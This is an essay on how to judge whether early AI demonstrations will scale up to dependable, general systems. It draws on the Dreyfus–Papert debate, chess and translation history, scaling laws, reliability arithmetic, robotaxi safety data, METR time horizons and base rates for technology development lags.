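According to an article on common sense in Nautilus, starting with simple cases works for building bridges and learning to walk, because the lessons carry over to harder cases. It works badly when events are "long-tailed", meaning that a great many kinds of event are each extremely rare. Suppose 100 common kinds of sentence make up 80% of all text and 100,000 rare kinds make up the rest. A team that writes rules for the common kinds will quickly cover 80% of text, but writing rules for 1,000 of the rare kinds will then add only 0.2 percentage points. The team needs a method that can handle kinds of sentence it has never seen.

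### Papert's reply

Dreyfus concluded from this record that digital computers were probably close to their limit. In a long and scornful draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT mathematician Papert (1968) replied that Dreyfus had most of his facts wrong. For example, Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play a new program by Richard Greenblatt, and it beat him easily. Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. That is fair for that one sentence, but he had used the weakness of those programs as evidence that computers were near their limit.

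Papert also accused Dreyfus of ignoring quantities. Dreyfus never asked whether a computer a million times larger could succeed at a task where a small one failed. He had also argued that checkers suits computers and chess does not, partly because a checkers program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. Even with only five legal moves per turn, the program would have to search 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, lines of play. At a million lines a second, a single move would take three years. The number of lines grows with depth in the same way in checkers as in chess, but more slowly.

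Failed forecasts can have causes that have nothing to do with the limits of computers. Papert listed four kinds of barrier:

- **Turing barriers:** no finite machine can do the task.
- **Theory barriers:** nobody yet knows how to do it.
- **Economic barriers:** nobody will pay for it.
- **People barriers:** too few capable people are working on it.

Dreyfus and Papert disagreed about machines that read print. In 1957, one researcher had promised them within about two years. Dreyfus observed in 1965 that no versatile reader was in sight, while the Moon project, which had been science fiction a few years earlier, was well under way. Papert answered that the Moon project had 10,000 times the research budget. The hard part was making print readers cheaper than human transcribers, and by 1968 customers could choose from several dozen kinds.

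Papert thought Dreyfus had also mistaken maturity for stagnation. The first aviation researchers built and flew whole aircraft, but later a metallurgist could make an important contribution without being able to do either. Greenblatt had designed his program so that programmers could easily understand and change it. Papert considered this more important than how well it played, just as the Wrights' method of control mattered more than the twelve seconds their first flight lasted.

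This is a good reason not to judge a method by its first results, but it makes stagnation hard to recognise, because almost any lack of visible progress could mean that researchers are doing valuable technical work. Beating one philosopher also didn't show that a program would later beat the world champion, and anyone who concluded in 1968 that it did would have made the mistake Bar-Hillel described.

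### How chess and translation improved

Chess programs did go on to beat the world champion, mostly by searching faster. Programmers used alpha-beta pruning to reduce the number of lines of play a program had to search. Once the program finds a reply that makes a move worse than one it has already examined, it stops looking at that move. If it examines the best moves first, it can search eight half-moves ahead by considering about 2 × 35⁴, or 3 million, lines instead of 2.25 trillion, and still choose an equally good move. Each extra half-move multiplies the work by about 6 instead of 35.

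In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson, who had helped build the chess machine Belle, made versions of it play one another at different search depths. Over the depths he tested, each extra half-move added roughly 200 rating points, enough to score about 75% against the shallower version. Belle was rated about 2,250 and the best human players about 2,800, so one could estimate that Belle would have to search three half-moves deeper to match a champion. Each extra half-move took about six times as much computing, so three would take about 6³ = 216 times as much. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, it examined about 1,250 times as many positions per second as Belle. The estimate was too low by a factor of about six, but it was far better than anything Simon could have calculated in 1957.

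Simon's predicted date for a computer chess champion was thirty years too early. Dreyfus had thought digital computers could handle chess only to a small extent, because it required a global sense of the board. According to American Heritage, most people eventually took Deep Blue's win as a sign that complex calculation is enough to play chess. The same search methods did little for translation or conversation.

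Translation improved only after researchers changed the method. In the 1990s they built systems that used large collections of translated documents to estimate which words and phrases correspond, and in the 2010s they turned to neural networks. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation. Language models can now work out which kind of pen holds a toy box, although nobody wrote the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought a translation program would need. He was right that a translator has to know about the world, but did not foresee that a machine could learn so much of this from text.

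Dreyfus was still right that an early success is not a reason to expect the last step to succeed, and researchers who trusted in bigger dictionaries were wrong. But he also predicted that significant progress in areas such as translation and chess would have to await "computers of an entirely different sort", and ordinary digital computers went on to make that progress. By 1992 he was saying that the attempt to build general intelligence from facts and rules had failed. He welcomed neural networks, which learn from examples, as a more plausible approach.

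Methods can stall for very different reasons. In 1965, chess programs and translation programs both looked stuck. Chess programs mainly needed more speed and better pruning, whereas word-by-word translation had no way to use context. An observer could not have seen this difference from the disappointing results alone.

### Conditions for extending a result

A small success is good evidence for a larger one when three conditions hold. First, the mechanism that produced it must also work at the larger scale. Second, researchers must have measured performance at several scales, so that there is a trend to extend. Third, there must be no known component that the full-scale system needs but the method can't supply.

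| Demonstration | Same mechanism at full scale? | Measured at several scales? | Known missing component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi's test piles | Yes | Yes, in about thirty piles | None for the chain reaction |
| Chess by search, early 1980s | Yes | Yes, by search depth | None |
| Word-by-word translation | No | No | A way to use context |
| STUDENT | No | No | Knowledge of what words mean |

Meeting these conditions makes it reasonable to expect a method to extend, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Bosch's small converters ran for years, and nobody knew the design lacked anything until hot hydrogen burst the larger tubes. A method that fails a condition may still succeed later if its developers find the missing part.

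Dreyfus asked for a measurement of this kind. In the 1960s Ross Quillian built a program that stored the meanings of 50 to 60 words as a network of connected facts. Minsky estimated that it held a few hundred facts and guessed that great intelligence would take a million. Dreyfus wanted to know whether the stored data grew in proportion to the number of words or exponentially, but he found no answer. Developers of language models have measured much more thoroughly how performance changes with scale.

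### Scaling laws

During training, a language model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers measure its prediction error as the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its error is 0.69 if it gives every correct token a probability of 50%, and about 1.97 if it gives them 14%.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that this error falls along a smooth curve as developers add computing power. The curve is a power law:

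error = (*C*₀ / *C*)^0.05

*C* is the amount of computing used in training, and *C*₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the error by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, an 11% cut. Halving the error would take 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much computing. Because each gain takes more computing than the last, the curve is more like Dreyfus's vehicle near the speed of light than his man in the tree.

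This formula can't hold forever, because it implies that a large enough model would predict text almost perfectly. Nobody can always know what a writer will put next. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind added a floor in 2022, after training more than 400 models:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives an error of 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Increasing both *N* and *D* tenfold takes about 100 times as much computing and lowers the error to 1.81. The typical probability the model gives to the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 16.3%.

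The floor of 1.69 is an estimate. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed data from the same experiments and put it at about 1.82. The floor also doesn't mark the human level. Language models already predict the next token better than people do, but they remain worse than people at many other things.

A small improvement in the average, such as from 14.4% to 16.3%, can hide a large change in ability. Suppose one token in 1,000 depends on difficult reasoning, such as the name of the murderer at the end of a detective story. If a model's probability for those tokens rises from 10% to 90%, its average error falls by only ln 9 / 1,000, or about 0.002. Conversely, a model could lower its average error by more than that just by getting better at punctuation.

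Lower prediction error usually goes with better results on tests of knowledge, language and coding, so it is evidence of growing ability. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. The company acknowledged that some other abilities were still hard to predict. Language models therefore meet the condition about measurement for prediction error and some skills, but nobody has a similar curve relating computing power to general intelligence.

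### The dispute over language models

Constructing Modern Knowledge's *Why Is A 60-Year-Old AI Argument Suddenly Everywhere?* describes a revival of Dreyfus's 1965 critique amid current enthusiasm for AI. His critique was mainly about programs that followed rules written by people, so it doesn't apply directly to models that learn from examples. But we can still ask of these models, as he did of earlier programs, whether there is a reason to believe that more steps of the same kind lead to AGI.

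People who think the methods behind language models will extend to general intelligence can point to the range of tasks these models already do. Among early programs, the Logic Theorist proved theorems and STUDENT solved algebra problems, but neither could do the other's task. A single language model can do both, as well as translate and write software, and developers got much of this range by training larger networks on more text. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that exploit growing computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge, including in chess. But in 2025 he argued that language models were a dead end, because they learn to imitate what people write instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

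Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, still maintained in 2026 that language models would not lead to human-level intelligence. He thinks a machine needs an internal model of how the world works so that it can predict the results of its actions and plan, and that text alone can't provide one. He has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. The text used to train a large language model contains about the same amount of data, and a person would need more than 100,000 years to read it.

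The comparison shows that children learn from very different material and need far less language. It is a weaker argument that vision is essential. Each moment's view is nearly the same as the last, so most of those bytes add little, and people blind from birth develop ordinary general intelligence.

LeCun has also made specific predictions, and at least one failed. In January 2022 he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a far more powerful successor to GPT-3 would never learn this. ChatGPT could answer such questions within about a year. Like Dreyfus on chess, he had supported a general argument with an example of something machines could soon do. The general argument may still be right, because describing a moving table is much easier than controlling a robot that clears one. LeCun left Meta to start a company that builds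 the kind of system he recommends, so he has a commercial interest in the answer, as do the companies that sell language models.

Another possible obstacle is that developers will run out of human writing to train AI on. Brooks compared current AI to aircraft, which can't reach the Moon because they run out of air, but he did not say what AI would run out of. In 2024 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Developers have since relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and learns from which attempts succeed. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and it is less clear how far it extends to work that is hard to check.

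Many researchers share these doubts, but survey answers depend on the wording of the question. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Asked about the chance that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". People who think language models need one modest addition could give that answer, as could people who think they can't lead to AGI. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning and new memory systems count as scaling up the approaches of early 2025. The result is good evidence that few of these researchers expected size alone to be enough, but it doesn't show how many would reject language models as a part of AGI.

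Results from 2026 have weakened the claim that language models can only repeat what they have read. ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar games whose rules they must work out as they play. On the same standard harness, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra. The increase doesn't show that size was responsible, because the two models may differ in training methods as well as size.

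Memory features designed by OpenAI then raised the score to nearly 100%. Supporters can reasonably take this to suggest that missing components are easy to add. Critics can reply that the features keep a record of the current game and do not change the model's permanent knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for long-term memory storage, so two and a half years of development had not produced that ability.

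A fairer test of the disagreement would be to give a model an unfamiliar job for several months and see whether it improves as a new employee would. If a model passed after more of the current kind of training, the case for language models as the route to AGI would be much stronger. If developers first had to invent a new way for it to learn, Sutton and LeCun would be right that something essential was missing. Even then, the language model might be part of the finished system, much as Fermi's pile led to the reactors that made plutonium for a bomb, although the bomb's design was quite different from the pile's.

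## Measuring the distance from a working demonstration to dependable use

Even if language models are the right route to AGI, their developers may have years of work left after the first impressive system, because people who rely on a machine need it to succeed nearly every time. Engineers count success rates in nines. In 1,000 attempts, a system with one nine (90%) fails about 100 times, one with two nines (99%) about 10 times, and one with three nines (99.9%) about once.

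Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, calls the effort to add nines of reliability a "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said that every nine takes the same amount of work and that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine. If a product needs five nines, reaching the first removes 90% of the failures but is only a fifth of the work. Karpathy estimated that his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in five years.

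It is not obvious why each nine should take the same amount of work. At 90%, engineers see about one failure in every ten attempts, but at 99.9% they need about 1,000 attempts to see one. If most of the work were finding failures, each nine would take ten times as much work as the last. The work per nine would then stay the same only if each attempt took a tenth as much work to test, for example because a growing fleet of cars reports its own problems.

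Brooks gives a slower timetable in his third law of robotics. He writes that a robot technology needs ten or more years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration before it is cheap and works 99.9% of the time. Each additional nine of reliability takes ten more years, so 99.999% would take at least thirty. He explains that a robot in a customer's home has no engineers beside it when it attempts a task for the eight-thousandth time. Its makers have to find out where it fails and redesign it to prevent those failures.

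Both men think each additional nine of reliability takes about as long as the last, but Karpathy's five years at Tesla imply about two years per nine, while Brooks estimates ten. These are practitioners' estimates, and neither man gives a record of failure rates over time. Karpathy wasn't sure how many nines his team had added, and Brooks is describing physical robots that have to be cheap enough to sell. Their experience is good evidence that a working demonstration comes early in development, but much weaker evidence of how many years the rest will take.

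### The arithmetic of reliability

Long tasks need very reliable steps. If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* steps, and its errors are independent and uncorrected, it completes the whole task with probability *p*ⁿ.

| Success per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A system that looks good in a five-step demonstration can therefore be useless for a job with a hundred steps. But the table understates the success rate of a system that notices its own mistakes. If the system catches every failed step and can try again, with the same 90% chance each time, one retry raises its chance of completing a step to 99%, and two raise it to 99.9%. Retrying doesn't help if the step fails for the same reason each time, or if the first failure has already caused damage that can't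 be undone.

It takes a long run of successes to show that a system is reliable. The lowest success rate that *n* flawless runs support at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which *p*ⁿ = 0.05, because a system with a lower success rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a streak. One flawless run supports a success rate of only 5%. It takes 29 flawless runs to support 90%, about 299 to support 99%, and about 2,995 to support 99.9%.

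Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service* describes its writer's five rides in San Francisco, three with Waymo and one each with Zoox and Tesla. All five were "basically flawless", but five successes in five rides only support a success rate of at least about 55%, at 95% confidence. The writer didn't think the rides proved much either, since human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so even 100 perfect rides would be unsurprising. Zoox's car could go only to a dozen or so destinations the company had picked, and Tesla's had a safety driver behind the wheel.

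The writer concludes that only large driverless services on public roads produce enough data to judge a self-driving system. But regulators want to know that the cars are safe before they allow such a service.

### From a truck in 1986 to robotaxis

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of any AI system going from demonstration to use. In 1986 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck that drove itself on roads. The next year Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues in Munich had a van drive itself along an empty stretch of autobahn at up to 96 kilometres per hour. In 1995 a Carnegie Mellon car crossed the United States and steered itself for 98.2% of 2,849 miles, which is nearly two nines (99%) by distance. The researchers on board worked the accelerator and brakes, and steered the remaining 51 miles or so.

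Google started its self-driving project, now called Waymo, in 2009. In about 2014, a friend who worked there took Karpathy for a ride around Palo Alto. The car drove perfectly, and Karpathy thought the technology was very close to ready. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023.

Karpathy could not have judged from his ride how close the car was to dependable use. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that human drivers in the cities where Waymo operates have about 4.06 crashes serious enough to report to the police per million miles. That is one every 246,000 miles. If his ride was ten miles long, a car as safe as a human driver would crash about once in 24,600 such rides, which is more than four nines of reliability. He would have needed about 74,000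 rides without a crash to be 95% confident that the car was at least that safe.

He could not have judged from a good ride which companies would succeed, either. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise was also carrying passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco in 2023, but GM gave up on its robotaxis in December 2024.

### People in the control room

Karpathy told Patel that the empty driver's seat in a self-driving car can be deceptive because people in remote operations centres help the cars. He said that "we haven't actually removed the person", only moved them out of sight. He added that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system.

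Waymo has since published some of them. Waymo (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, which together drove more than four million miles a week. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about half of the agents were in the Philippines, and that Waymo said the agents advised the cars but did not directly control them.

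Those numbers imply that by 2026 Waymo's cars needed help much less often than every couple of minutes, the rate Brooks gave for San Francisco's two big fleets. Four million miles a week is about 24,000 miles an hour, so at an average of 16 miles per hour, about 1,500 cars would be moving at any moment. If each had needed help every two minutes, the 70 agents would have faced about 750 requests a minute, more than ten each.

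The staffing figures don't show how often the cars needed help. The office of Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, put that question to seven companies in February 2026, and Markey later asked federal regulators to investigate the industry's use of remote staff. Tesla's remote staff sometimes drive the cars. Playtech's *Cinci accidente Tesla Robotaxi ridică întrebări despre cine conduce* reports that a remote human was controlling the car in five of the 36 incidents reported for Tesla's robotaxis. Nobody was hurt in those five. Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate a failure rate.

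### The safety record in late 2026

The best independent evidence comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact, such as a car scraping its underside on a kerb, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

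Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes. At the human rate of 4.06 per million miles, they would have had about 203, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The overall reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

Waymo's own figures are newer and more favourable. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that, over 271 million miles to the end of June 2026, the company claimed 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. Critics object that the comparison group includes old cars and distracted drivers, so much of the advantage may come from automatic emergency braking, which ordinary new cars can also have. This is a fair objection to calling the software a better driver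 than an attentive person in a modern car, but it matters less to a passenger whose alternative is an average driver.

Even 271 million miles is too few for a reliable comparison of deaths, the rarest and worst outcome. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance. A difference of one or two from that number could easily be due to chance.

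Measured reliability also depends on what counts as a failure, and crashes are only one kind. At IIHS's rate for Waymo of 64 crashes in 50 million miles, a ten-mile ride avoids a reportable crash 99.999% of the time, or about five nines. The success rate would be lower if a ride also had to avoid wrong turns and sudden stops. *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (Hively, 2026) lists both among passengers' complaints. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars deal with construction sites, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

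Ramirez reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in 15 US cities in October 2026 and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027. In February its cars were driving four million miles a week, or roughly one in every 14,000 miles that Americans drive.

Karpathy told Patel that self-driving was "nowhere near done". He would call it done when people no longer needed a driving licence, and he thought Waymo had few cars because they weren't yet economical. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, replied that Waymo already "works great" and that the economics would follow. Safety data since then support Zvi on how well the cars drive, but whether they will become economical is still an open question. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports a record 1.5 million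 driverless rides in California in September, but nearly half of the miles Waymo drove were without a paying passenger.

The time self-driving cars took to go from demonstration to dependable use depends on which demonstration is counted as the start. A public driverless service came 33 years after Dickmanns' van, but only about six years after Karpathy's 2014 ride. The van showed that a computer could keep a vehicle on an empty road, whereas the car Karpathy rode in was already doing the job that Waymo now sells. Someone who compares an AI system with self-driving cars has to say which of the two demonstrations it resembles.

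### Do language models start further along?

Patel objected to using self-driving as a guide to AI in general. He argued that engineers spent much of the time giving cars dependable perception and enough common sense to handle something new, such as a person in the road waving them down. Current language models already have these abilities, in his view, so putting them to work in a new field might be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

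Karpathy wasn't sure how much language models can do without further development. He granted that they are far more general than a driving system, but said they still make many mistakes and have gaps that developers need to fill. He also accepted Patel's point that another copy of a model costs much less than another car, and said purely digital work is a million times easier to change than anything physical.

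Waymo's expansion partly supports Patel. The company took eleven years to open its first public driverless service and only six more to reach 15 cities, so most of the work carried over to new cities. But its cars' advantage over human drivers was half as large in San Francisco as in Phoenix, and they still had trouble with freeway construction sites after more than 200 million miles. General understanding seems to reduce the work needed to make a system dependable in each new setting, but not eliminate it.

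Karpathy also argued that serious software has the same problem with errors as self-driving cars, since one mistake can leak the personal details of millions of people. He was responding to the common view that the cars took so long because a driving error can kill, while an error in most office work can't. Patel put the human standard for driving at one mistake every 400,000 miles, or about every seven years. An AI system also works faster than a person, so the same error rate would produce mistakes more often. If it wrote as much code in a week as a programmer writes in a year, one disaster per seven years of human work would become one every seven weeks.

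### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's tests of AI agents show a similar gap in software work. METR times skilled people on tasks, has AI systems attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each system's success rate to how long the tasks take people. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate.

On METR's older set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's slightly older GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had time horizons of 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes. The newer model was well ahead at 50% success but slightly behind when the required success rate rose to 80%.

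If Claude Opus 4.5 had been equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, its horizon at 80% would have been 93 minutes, about a third of its horizon at 50%. The measured figure is much shorter because the model failed some short tasks while completing some very long ones. Its failures depended on the kind of task as well as the length, so the calculation with 20 independent steps would predict its results poorly.

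The newest usable pair of estimates is for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On a revised set of tasks, METR put the model's time horizon at about 12 hours for 50% success and a little over an hour for 80%. METR estimated at least 16 hours at 50% for the later Claude Mythos Preview, but considers measurements above that length unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

Even an 80% success rate falls short of one nine (90%), and METR's curve can be used to estimate how long further nines would take. With the figures for Claude Opus 4.5, moving from 99% to 99.9% on tasks of a fixed length would require the 50% horizon to grow about fiftyfold, or just under six doublings. If horizons double every four months, as they roughly have recently, that would take about two years, close to Karpathy's pace at Tesla. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR chose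 a type of curve on which every further nine takes about the same number of doublings. METR has too few tasks to check whether real systems follow the curve at such high success rates.

### Readiness falls as generality rises

A developer can make a system more reliable by narrowing what it has to do. Zoox, for example, did this by choosing the destinations. Fernando Martínez-Plumed, Emilia Gómez and José Hernández-Orallo built this trade-off into NASA's readiness scale in *Futures of artificial intelligence through technology readiness levels* (2021). They take a technology such as machine translation or a virtual assistant, list versions of it from narrow to general, and give each a readiness level. On their charts, readiness falls as generality rises. Narrow versions are often products in daily use, while the most general ones are still research.

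Automated driving shows why giving a whole technology one readiness level would mislead. IIHS describes the upper levels of the car industry's own automation scale. At Level 2, which ordinary buyers can get from General Motors or Ford, the car helps but the driver must stay alert. Waymo's cars are at Level 4, so they need no human supervision under certain conditions. A Level 5 car would drive itself under all conditions, and none exists. On NASA's readiness scale, driver assistance is at level 9, and so, arguably, is a robotaxi service within the cities it covers, but a car that can drive itself anywhere is much lower.

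AGI is at the general end of any such chart by definition. A coding assistant that millions of people use has high readiness as a coding assistant, but this doesn't raise the readiness of a system that could do most cognitive work. A better sign of progress would be a rise in the whole curve, with the same system becoming dependable at more kinds of jobs. Martínez-Plumed and his colleagues assigned their levels by judgement, so two careful people could draw somewhat different curves for the same technology.

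### When low reliability is enough

Some work doesn't require nines of reliability, because someone can check the result quickly before anyone relies on it. Suppose a report takes a person two hours to write and ten minutes to check. If half of an AI system's drafts are good, she will check two drafts on average, which takes 20 minutes. If only one draft in twenty is good, she will spend an average of 200 minutes checking, longer than writing the report herself. She breaks even when one draft in twelve is good, a success rate of about 8%, as long as the drafts take almost no time or money to produce and she notices every bad one.

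If checking takes 90 minutes instead of ten, the system has to succeed 75% of the time to break even. The calculation is also wrong if the checker mistakes bad drafts for good ones. If half of the drafts are bad and the checker misses one bad draft in ten, about 9% of the reports she accepts will be wrong.

When a program can check the output, as with mathematical proofs, the break-even rate is close to zero because wrong answers can be discarded. The rate is much higher for driving, where a bad left turn can't be undone. Most jobs that an AGI would have to do fall in between. A lawyer can check a citation in a minute, but may not find out for years that a contract is missing a clause.

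## Estimating the time from prototype to full-scale device

Engineers who know what work remains can still be badly wrong about how long it will take. Forecasters can check such estimates against a base rate, the typical time comparable technologies took to get from a prototype to a full-scale device. Calculating one requires choosing a starting event, an end event and a set of past cases, and each choice can change the result by decades.

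### Choosing the start, the end and the cases

Four successful projects took very different lengths of time to get from prototype to full-scale device. BASF had an ammonia plant about 4 years after Haber's demonstration, the atomic bomb came less than 3 years after Fermi's pile, and astronauts landed on the Moon 43 years after Goddard's rocket. Flight took 10 years if the endpoint is the first scheduled airline and 32 if it is the DC-3. The median of the four intervals is therefore about 7 years or about 18, depending on which aircraft counts as full-scale.

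Leaving out unfinished projects such as fusion power makes development look faster than it is, because slow projects are the most likely to be unfinished. More than 70 years have passed since the hydrogen bomb of 1952 without a fusion power station, which is enough to put fusion last in the list even though nobody knows the final figure.

| End of the interval for flight | Median without fusion | Median with fusion |
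|---|---|---|
| First scheduled airline, 1914 | 7 years | 10 years |
| DC-3 airliner, 1936 | 18 years | 32 years |

Changing one end date and adding one case raises the estimate from 7 years to 32. Changing a start date can matter as much. If the fusion interval starts with the 2022 ignition shot, it has lasted less than four years so far and is almost useless for estimating how long fusion will take.

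The starting date is especially hard to fix for AI. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, traces today's language models back to 1943, when two researchers published the first computational model of a neuron. The version that modern networks use became standard in 1960, and in 2012 deep networks replaced older methods for labelling images. By 2012, development had taken 69 years counting from 1943, or 52 counting from 1960. Counting from 2012, ChatGPT took only ten years.

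With this much freedom, a forecaster can get nearly any answer. A reader commenting on *observed patterns around major technological advancements* claims that people who find smooth patterns in the history of nuclear weapons pick the time window and the measure to fit a narrative. A forecaster can guard against this by defining AGI first, choosing an end event that matches the definition, and reporting how the answer changes under other reasonable choices.

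### Measured lags

Economists have measured development lags more systematically, though over different intervals. In 1991 Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 76 large American firms about new products and processes that had depended on recent academic research. On average, about seven years passed between the research and the first commercial use. However, he counted only research from the previous 15 years, so his average excludes ideas that took longer to reach the market.

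*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Robert Gross and colleagues, 2018) followed energy technologies from invention to widespread use and found intervals of 20 to almost 70 years. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and they adopted newer technologies faster than older ones. That average includes the time technologies took to spread from rich countries to poor ones.

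If AGI is defined by what a system can do, Mansfield's interval has the most suitable endpoint, which is when the first version goes on sale. But his cases were ordinary industrial products, and few of their makers were trying to do anything as broad as matching people across most cognitive tasks. The longer figures are better guides to when AGI would be in general use.

### Brooks's four time scales

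Brooks argues that people make bad forecasts because they confuse four processes that run at different speeds:

| Process | Brooks's estimate |
|---|---|
| Turning a research idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer |
| Generating hype | Very fast; advertisements for AI agents covered San Francisco's buses within about a year |
| Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware |
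| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of use at scale |

He adds that many people often rush to build on a solid demonstration, producing major improvements on the same idea every six months or so. An observer who sees only this period will overestimate how fast the whole process moves.

His example for software is Unix, an operating system that Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Linux, a free version, appeared in 1991. All computer science students knew of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012. It now runs on most of the computers behind online services and on billions of mobile devices.

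Brooks, in *Deployment at scale takes decades*, gives an example from his own work. In 1985 he and a team in Toulouse independently published the same idea for robots that make maps. A robot's estimate of its position drifts as it moves around. When the robot recognises a place it has already visited, it can work out how far its estimate has drifted and correct the map of the whole route. Other researchers soon improved the mathematics, and hundreds of people then worked on the problem for 20 years. The method still took about thirty years to start becoming practical, and it became practical at large scale because of cheap graphics chips, which companies were buying for deep learning. When a technology depends on an advance in another field, its own rate of progress is a poor guide to when it will become practical.

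Brooks chose these examples, so they show that long delays happen but not how common they are. Some recent software has spread much faster than he says is typical. In October 2025, OpenAI said 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. Brooks could reply that trying a chatbot is much easier than rebuilding a business around one, and his 20-year figure is mainly about that slower change.

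When a reader of his essay suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, Brooks called this the mistake of thinking that "this time is different". Comin and Hobijn's results partly support the reader, since countries adopted newer technologies sooner. But this trend is not a reason to expect a technology to remake the economy in two years.

Brooks's longest estimates also start after a good product exists, so they are evidence against forecasts that AGI will soon transform the economy, but not against forecasts that someone will soon build it. Only his estimate for research bears on the date of the first AGI system. If AGI still needs an idea that nobody has had yet, his figures imply at least 10 to 20 years. If current methods are enough, the field is already in the gold rush, and he gives no figure for how long a gold rush takes to produce a finished device.

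### How often past technologies jumped ahead

An average lag would also be misleading if progress often came in sudden leaps. *Discontinuous progress investigation*, by the research group AI Impacts (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), examined how often such leaps have happened. The researchers started with inventions that seemed likely to have caused a leap, such as the cotton gin, and collected historical figures for 38 measures of progress in about 21 areas.

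The researchers fitted a line or an exponential curve to each measure's past progress, then calculated how many years each new advance would have taken at the old rate. Suppose a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year, and five years later a new machine takes it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the researchers would record a jump of 95 years. They counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if they judged it clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend.

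| Type of jump | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| At least 100 years, and robust | 14 | 12 |

Ten events caused all 14 of the large, robust jumps. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any year, or about 1% in a decade. These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked where jumps seemed likely.

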